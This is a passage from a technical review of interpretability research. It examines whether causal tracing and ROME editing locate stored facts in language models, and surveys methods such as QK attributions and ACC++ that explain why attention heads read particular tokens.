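A finding by Patrawala and colleagues weakly supports the same inference. The number of cases per token in which one layer partly reverses the previous layer rises by roughly one for every 1,000 tokens of context. However, they measured the directions in which layers write, not how the layers' effects on the output combine. Researchers could test the inference directly by corrupting passages of increasing length at a fixed distance and patching the same heads in both directions each time.

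## Factual recall as a test of localisation

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the model must have learned the fact in training and stored it somewhere in its weights. In 2022, researchers proposed an unusually specific location for such facts. Others have since tested that claim in several ways, so factual recall is a good case for checking whether a successful intervention shows where a behaviour comes from.

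### Causal tracing and the middle MLP layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the location with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the corrupted run, they kept the original prompt but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

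Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the stream at the end of the prompt in late layers also raised the probability, as expected. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

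Meng and colleagues then repeated the test while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention outputs made no comparable difference. The MLPs in between must therefore add something necessary for the answer.

From this, they inferred that middle MLP layers store facts. When the model reaches the last token of the subject's name, these layers output what they have stored about it, and attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact.

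To test this, they tried to rewrite facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Each MLP ends with a matrix $W$ that converts neuron activations into the layer's output. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table, in which the activations for "Space Needle" are a key $k_*$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

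$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other associations small. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in nearly all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer still had the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

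### Three stages of recall

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to study how the stored information reaches the final position, where the model predicts the answer. On a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the final position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music". Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer, here "Apple", by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Information about the relation, here ownership, therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the subject does.

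Geva and colleagues proposed that factual recall has three stages. In the first, early MLP layers add many related concepts to the representation of the subject's last token. When they converted the residual stream at the end of "Iron Man" into vocabulary scores, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, nearly half of the top 50 tokens in later layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

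Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the final position, where attention heads extract the one attribute the prompt asks for. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the model's answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads weren't simply copying the subject's most prominent concept.

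The attention heads may even store some of the facts. In 30.2 percent of these extractions, Geva and colleagues found that the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. They found such links in 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. They interpreted the weights by projecting them onto the model's vocabulary, which only approximates what a head does with a real activation. Still, the result suggests another reason why restoring the subject's activations in causal tracing could bring back "Seattle". A later head may need those activations as input but supply the fact from its own weights.

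### Editing works where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best near the layers where tracing effects were largest, with both averaged across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If the model stores a particular fact in layer 17, editing layer 17 should work especially well for that fact.

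They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows, restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and scored the edits as

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

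where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of it.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8 percent.

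This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. That left few failures for tracing to predict, and the 94.7 percent probably mainly reflects the poorer results in the last layer.

But the result also held where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

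The ceiling effect is a problem for the original argument because if an edit succeeds in almost any layer, its success in one layer can't confirm that the layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information built up over many other layers. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, namely where activations carry information about a fact and where changing the weights can alter the answer.

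### Patches that open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention could succeed in a layer that the model doesn't use for the task. They studied patches along a single direction in a component's activation space. If $h$ is the activation in the current run, $h'$ is the activation in the other run and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

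$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

This patch can change the output only if the two runs differ along $v$ and a change along $v$ can affect the output. A direction that the model uses to carry the information has both properties. But a direction can also have both if it is a mixture of two others that each have only one.

Their example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

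$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

Neuron 3 does all the work. Neuron 1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. The table shows what happens if we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| What we patch | Neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
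| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch changes the output to 5 without changing neuron 3. The two runs differ along this direction only because of neuron 1, but the patch spreads the difference over neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 2 gets a value it never has in normal use, which opens a second route to the output. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network normally sends information along this direction.

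#### An illusory direction and a real one

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether to avoid the first or the second name, and the name movers, but it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find the direction in this MLP whose patch best reversed the signal. They did the same in the residual stream just after layer 8:

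| What they patched at the final token | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output, which makes such parts easy to find.

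Patching the direction in the residual stream is their example of a patch that succeeds for the right reason. The patch kept most of its effect without the part of the direction that the name movers cannot read. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names.

Makelov and colleagues also searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights, adding the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output. This direction had a stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP, so finding such a direction reveals little about what a layer has learned. The researchers expect the same problem in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

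#### From patches to edited facts

The same pattern appears in factual recall. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL by patching one direction in an MLP at the subject's last token. These patches could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

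ROME, a rank-one edit, resembles such a patch. It adds a matrix $ab^\top$ to $W$, so for neuron activations $x$ the MLP's output changes by $(b\cdot x)\,a$. A patch along $v$ changes it by $(v\cdot x' - v\cdot x)\,Wv$. Both add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by a number calculated from the activations. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch of this kind, some rank-one edit has the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. Conversely, a slightly more general intervention along one direction closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the intervention's disconnected part almost completely eliminated its effect.

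An edit can therefore read the subject from activations that the layer doesn't normally use and write the new answer into the stream, whether or not the layer stored the old one. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere. An edit's success in changing the model is therefore not evidence of where the fact was before.

#### A dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They think such patches reveal how networks distribute information over many neurons. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even neuron 3 in the toy network would fail it. The connected part of neuron 3's direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

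This calculation depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and the same direction gives 5 when rescaled to that length. But the mixed direction then also passes the test, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The toy network therefore illustrates how the problem arises, but we can't use it to check whether this test detects the problem.

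Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction reverses only 4.2 percent of answers, which they consider too few to show that the direction does anything meaningful. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads share the signal, so a single component can matter without reversing many answers. Wu and colleagues' objection does not apply to the patches that change facts, because those patches do change the model's answer.

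The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but their result with random weights makes it less likely, since an untrained layer can't have learned such signals.

### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers must process a subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

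The first operation, lock, finds the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. It copies the activations at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, so that they stop changing. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" after this copying. On average, this was layer 4.6 of Llama's 32 and layer 8.0 of Qwen's 36.

The second operation, isolate, tests which layers before that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is":

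1. Take Merkel's embedding and feed it directly into a later layer, skipping the ones in between. Give the skipped layers the activations from the prompt about Gates.
2. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. If it answers "English", try a shorter jump.
3. Keep the longest jump that works, take the output of the layer it reached, and repeat from there.

In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 failed and a jump to layer 4 worked. The next jump reached layer 8. The result is a minimal path, meaning that the model needs every layer on it, though a shorter path might exist. To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but let the path continue up to the last layer:

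| Average per path | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Last layer needed | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Almost all the paths include several layers, so no single layer retrieves the fact. Qwen skips at least one layer in 78.6 percent of its primary paths, but Llama does so in only 33.1 percent. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen better than Llama, whose primary paths usually include every layer up to the last one needed.

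The search found an alternative path for 80.1 percent of the prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. An alternative only has to differ from the primary path, so the two may share some layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

#### Information that leaves the subject early

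A layer on the path can transform the subject's representation for the next layer or pass it to later tokens through attention. To separate these functions, Hochman and colleagues gave each path layer the Gates activations as input, so that later tokens would receive information about the wrong person from that layer, but restored the layer's correct output at the subject. If the model still answered "German", the layer was only transforming the representation.

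In Llama, 50.1 percent of primary paths and 80.6 percent of alternative paths needed at least one layer to pass information to later tokens. The figures for Qwen were 63.8 and 82.4 percent. About 15 percent of all paths needed this transfer in the first layer, before the model could plausibly have retrieved the fact. Perhaps later positions receive the name itself, and part of the recall happens there.

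Another test supports the idea that later tokens use more than the subject's final representation. The researchers gave the correct final representation to the layers above the end of the path, and the Gates activations to all earlier layers. Llama then failed on 44.5 percent of primary paths, and Qwen on 56.1 percent. For these prompts, the final representation alone is not enough, even though the model needs no further processing of the subject after the path ends.

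#### What the alternative paths may be

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. Their search is greedy, always taking the longest jump that works, so it can miss other paths and probably underestimates the redundancy. They also don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run or they are unused remnants of training.

The location of an alternative path also depends on the test. When the researchers replaced the Gates activations in the skipped layers with the path's most recent output, the average last layer of Llama's alternative paths moved from 13.9 to 17.7, while their average length changed only from 9.5 to 9.0. The primary paths barely changed, partly because the lock operation had already limited how far they could extend.

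Feeding a layer's output into another layer far above it also creates inputs that may never occur in normal use. The intervention could open a route that is otherwise inactive, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. The alternative paths therefore show what the model's layers can do, but not necessarily how the model normally recalls a fact. Researchers could investigate further by testing for self-repair, disrupting only the primary path and checking whether the layers on the alternative path then contribute more to the answer.

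### What remains of the original claim

Meng and colleagues located facts in MLPs, in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Of these three claims, the one about token position has the strongest support. Geva and colleagues also found the richest information about the subject there, and Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. This is a natural place for the model to gather information, because the causal mask makes it the first position that can attend to the whole name. Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that other positions matter too, since later tokens often need information from the subject before its representation is complete.

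The role of MLPs varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. The evidence for the role of the middle layers is even weaker. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), many traces of individual facts do not show the pattern that Meng and colleagues described, so the average may hide large differences between facts.

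It is also unclear whether ROME edits facts or only particular associations between words. The same 2024 paper reports that ROME scored much lower on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the edited statement, in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Meng and colleagues had already noted that edits work in only one direction. For example, a model that learns a new city for the Space Needle does not also learn a new landmark for that city.

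None of these experiments shows which weights store a fact. An MLP layer may be necessary because it puts the subject's representation into a form that a later head can use, while the head's own weights link the subject to the answer. Removing the MLP layer would then destroy the answer, and restoring its output would bring the answer back, even though the head stores the fact. The fact may also be spread across several layers.

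Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed at any step the computation needs, wherever the knowledge is. They did not edit any weights, so this remains a hypothesis. One could test this directly by editing each fact once in a layer on its primary path and once in a layer the path skips. If both edits worked equally well, the explanation would be wrong. That result would also make Makelov and colleagues' account more likely, in which an edit can create a route through a layer that the model wasn't using.

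## Explaining why attention reads one token and not another

In the three-stage account of factual recall, an attention head at the end of the prompt reads the subject's last token and extracts the answer. That account doesn't explain why the head reads this token instead of another. Premise 4 lets researchers skip the question by taking the attention pattern as given, which does little harm if, for example, a head always reads the previous token, but a lot if choosing the right token is the hard part of the task.

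### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Attribution graphs depend heavily on premise 4. Ameisen and colleagues developed them to trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. Most of the nodes are features, and each edge estimates how much one node adds to a later one. The researchers get the features by training a transcoder, a second network that predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a large set of features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position. Whatever the transcoder fails to predict goes into an error node, which has no inputs and no interpretation.

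The edge from feature $p$ to feature $q$ has the weight

$$A_{p\to q} = c_p\, w_{p\to q}$$

where $c_p$ is the activation of $p$, and $w_{p\to q}$ is how much each unit of $p$ adds to the input of $q$. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, so researchers can divide the credit among them exactly.

This works only if $w_{p\to q}$ is a constant. The signal between two token positions passes through attention, and the attention weights also depend on features, so doubling a feature could change where a head reads as well as what it copies. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by recording the attention patterns and normalisation divisors in an ordinary run and treating both as constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still builds its graphs this way.

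Within these limits, the graphs are useful. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the estimated influence of one feature on another and the effect of ablating the first feature. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, but they could usually remove about 90 percent of the nodes and lose only about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

Freezing attention hides why a head attends to a particular token, as the "Aunt Sally" prompt shows. In the invented numbers used earlier to illustrate PEAP, the induction head's attention weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if "Cousin" replaces the first "Aunt". The edge from "Sally" to the output would then fall from $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ to $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. Most of the edge therefore depends on the first "Aunt", but the graph attributes all of it to "Sally". As Kamath and colleagues put it, the graph explains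 only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

The graph can also leave out most of a cause's effect. When the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows very little influence from the word "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

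In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a way to fill this gap. If we write the residual streams at the query and key positions as sums of features, the head's score before the softmax becomes a sum with one term for every pair:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} c_p\, c_q\, \left(v_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_q\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $p$ runs over the features at the query position $i$, $q$ runs over those at the key position $j$, and $v_p$ and $v_q$ are the features' directions. The formula leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions.

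Suppose the query at position 14 contains one active feature, "aunt or uncle", and a constant bias. The key at position 6 contains two features, and the last factor in each product is the value that the head's weights give to that pair:

| Query at position 14 | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 3 | Key: "any name", activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt or uncle", activation 2 | $2 \times 3 \times 1.0 = 6.0$ | $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ |
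| Bias, always 1 | $1 \times 3 \times 0 = 0$ | $1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ |

Most of the total score of 7.4 comes from the match between the two aunt features, and most of the rest comes from a general tendency to read names.

Real attention scores have far more terms. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers list only the largest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a similar expansion that separates each position's average activation from the features specific to the text. The value of each feature pair depends only on the model's weights and the feature directions, so researchers can compute it once and reuse it on any prompt.

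### Assigning an edge to heads

A head may read a token for clear reasons and still contribute nothing to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. If the edge runs from feature $p$ at position $j$ to feature $q$ at position $i$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$c_p\, c_q\, \left(v_q^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_p\right) a_{ij}^h$$

The part in brackets is how strongly the head's OV circuit converts one feature into the other, and $a_{ij}^h$ is its attention weight.

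This formula describes a single step through one head. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, with too many possible chains of heads between them to calculate one by one. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, which gives the graph features after each layer. Every edge then connects neighbouring layers, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but never through a chain of them.

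Graphs that use the checkpoints lose the linear steps through MLP layers that transcoders provided, so their edges may be even more specific to one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Others have continued in that direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own interpretable nodes. It uses models from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

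### Changing which token the heads read

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the output. To test whether these heads read "Sally" because it is an aunt's name, Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at that token, but only in the calculation of the heads' attention scores. The heads could still copy "Sally" if they read it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead, so the change must have come from where the heads read.

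They had to steer about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect they needed this many because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many for the same effect. Freezing blocks reactions that would have strengthened the intervention's effect as well as those that would have weakened it, so the other heads' reactions must have weakened it on balance.

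In Haiku, unlike in the two-layer model, the earlier step, which copies information about "Aunt" to position 6, also depends on meaning. The heads that do this produce high attention scores when a first name is on the query side and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." is on the key side. Kamath and colleagues did not study the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions several people with titles.

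Several matches between query and key features can contribute to attention to one token. If a prompt gives an aunt's name as "Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and aunt-name features in the query and key match separately. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-name feature, are weak, so the two matches may be partly redundant.

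Haiku also completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Turning down the "opposite" features in the heads' queries made the model predict "petit" and its synonyms instead. Draye and colleagues found a similar mechanism in one of their sparse models, on a prompt where the answer was "small". Five connections between a query and a key carried 80 percent of the attribution from "large" features to that answer, and features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys most strongly.

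In the multiple-choice case, the prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the original graph, the answer "B" traced back to the letter itself and to features on the tokens after it. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads carrying these edges respond to "correct answer" features in the key. The query's bias gives the heads a constant tendency to read correct answers, which grows stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

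They tested this by turning down the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and adding them to option A's or C's, and report that the results supported the mechanism. The mechanism explains how the model picks out an option already marked as correct, but not how it knows that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that features for the year combine with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide what came from other tokens.

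### Heads that check whether two things match

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties and "No" to a feature for discordant statements, but found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated one. Both features receive strong input from the token "banana", and the small differences in that input did not explain why one prompt activates the first feature and the other the second.

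The model uses different heads for the two prompts. When the stated colour is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana"; when it is red, "discordance heads" do. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. Each set of heads then writes its own result, match or mismatch, to the residual stream. The model compares the colour with the fruit in the attention scores, which a graph with frozen attention treats as fixed.

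On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues turned down a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also reversed an answer. One head can therefore control the answer when amplified, but the model may not normally rely on a single head.

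Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone, but needs to check more before accepting an answer.

The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", the query contains features for numbers that go up in fives, which match "5" but not "6". Here too, there is no clear sign that the model calculates the sum first. The heads' weights also fit this account. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive in concordance heads, which favours similar queries and keys, and negative in discordance heads, which favours opposed ones. These are only a few cases, and it isn't clear which other properties the heads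 can check.

### What the score leaves out

QK attributions explain one token's score, but the attention that token gets depends on every token's score. In the invented example, "Sally" scores 7.4. If the other 13 tokens each score 0, "Sally" gets 99 percent of the attention. If one of them scores 9.4 instead, "Sally" gets only 12 percent, although none of its own terms have changed. A full explanation would also have to explain why the other tokens score lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to search for the important ones by hand.

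This is much harder in long texts, because there are millions of pairs of positions and each pair can have thousands of feature terms. Researchers who study long conversations may use coarser graphs in which each node is a whole turn.

Position encodings are another problem. In models that rotate queries and keys, each feature pair's contribution to the score changes with the distance between the tokens. The aunt match that adds 6.0 at a distance of eight tokens might add much less at 8,000. The simple formula leaves out this effect, although Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to all common kinds of attention.

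Error nodes can end a trace. In one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

It may also be a mistake to explain one head at a time. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each move information through any mixture of heads, and compared them with features restricted to one head. At the same accuracy, the restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active features, and these were harder to interpret. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, most pieces of the query and key matrices have weights in every head of a layer. They acknowledge that this is only weak evidence that the heads compute something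 together.

### Other ways to explain a choice of token

Several newer methods explain attention without training autoencoders for every layer. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the information that a head needs in order to attend to a given token. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, so that the score becomes

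$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each pair acts as a channel that raises the score when the stream at the query position points along $u_k$ and the stream at the key position points along $v_k$. The method finds a small set of channels and earlier components writing to them that accounts for the head attending more to this token than to others.

This is most informative if the channels correspond to meaningful features, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. In a toy model, a few channels accounted for the attention only when the tokens contained features that the head uses. In Pythia, attention on the IOI task generally depended on fewer channels as training progressed.

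*Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster by Franco and Crovella on the same work, avoids the nonlinear softmax by using relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. This measure is linear, but it can miss competition from another high-scoring token. In the invented example, when one other token's score rises to 9.4, relative attention for "Sally" falls only from 7.4 to 6.7, while the real attention weight falls from 99 to 12 percent.

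Franco and colleagues fixed this in a later version, ACC++, which treats each combination of an earlier component and a channel as a separate candidate. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the real attention weight. It then removes the strongest candidates one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. ACC++ also folds position rotations into the token vectors, so each head still needs only one QK matrix. The whole method requires a single run of the model.

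The new traces are much smaller, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges on IOI in Gemma 2-2B, down from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so its traces are smaller than the full computation partly because they omit those causes. Its removal test also measures the effect on the attention weight, not on the model's answer, although ablating the selected signals often did affect IOI performance.

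These traces show that one head can read the correct token in response to different signals. In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9 reads the correct name whether it comes first or second. If it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 responds to that mark. If it comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of important heads would include L9H9 in both cases without showing this difference.

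A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals. A signal counted as interpretable if another check found that its description fitted strongly activating examples better than random examples. This is a low standard, because a vague description can pass. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of signals met it, compared with only 31 percent in Gemma.

#### Testing a suspected reason

If researchers already suspect why a head chooses a token, they can test that reason directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, did this with prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A head could find the box from the word "jam" or from the jam's place in the list. For each possible reason, they multiplied queries by keys that match on that property and by keys that don't,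 and subtracted the averages:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

If everything else is the same on average, the difference isolates the directions that encode the property. In Llama 3.1 8B, list order usually occupied two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions instead had almost no effect.

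The method also shows how much of an attention score the suspected reasons leave unexplained. In a similar test with categories such as fruits and animals, swapping the category directions moved only part of the attention, so the heads must use something else too. But the method cannot identify what else they use, because it only tests properties that researchers define in advance.

#### Tracing credit without an intervention

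*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that traces credit backwards from the predicted token to the prompt. At each head, UNPACK divides the credit among the tokens the head reads and then among the components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, tracing through keys alone gave the correct name the most credit on 1 to 21 percent of prompts, depending on the settings. Tracing all three inputs raised this to between 51 and 97 percent.

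Some of the failures came from attention sinks. If we ignore the starting token, the ranges are 38 to 58 percent and 98 to 99 percent. Keys alone are not enough, but this comparison adds queries and values at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The method also gives the three inputs equal shares of the credit by default, which is a convention rather than a measurement. The researchers note that the method describes what the model computed on a prompt, not what would happen if something changed.

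| Method | What it explains | What it leaves fixed or untested | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | The score for one pair of tokens | The scores of competing tokens | Autoencoders for every layer |
| ACC++ | One attention weight | What caused the MLP outputs | One run and a threshold |
| Contrastive covariances | The part of a score due to a chosen property | Other properties, on average | A hypothesis and thousands of prompts |
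| UNPACK | Each token's credit for a prediction | What would happen under a change | One run and a rule for sharing credit |

### Whether a head does the same thing elsewhere

Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do on one prompt, but don't expect that to be all the heads do. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduce a tool for checking what heads do across a large and varied set of texts. They applied it to heads in Haiku, including one from the multiple-choice case.

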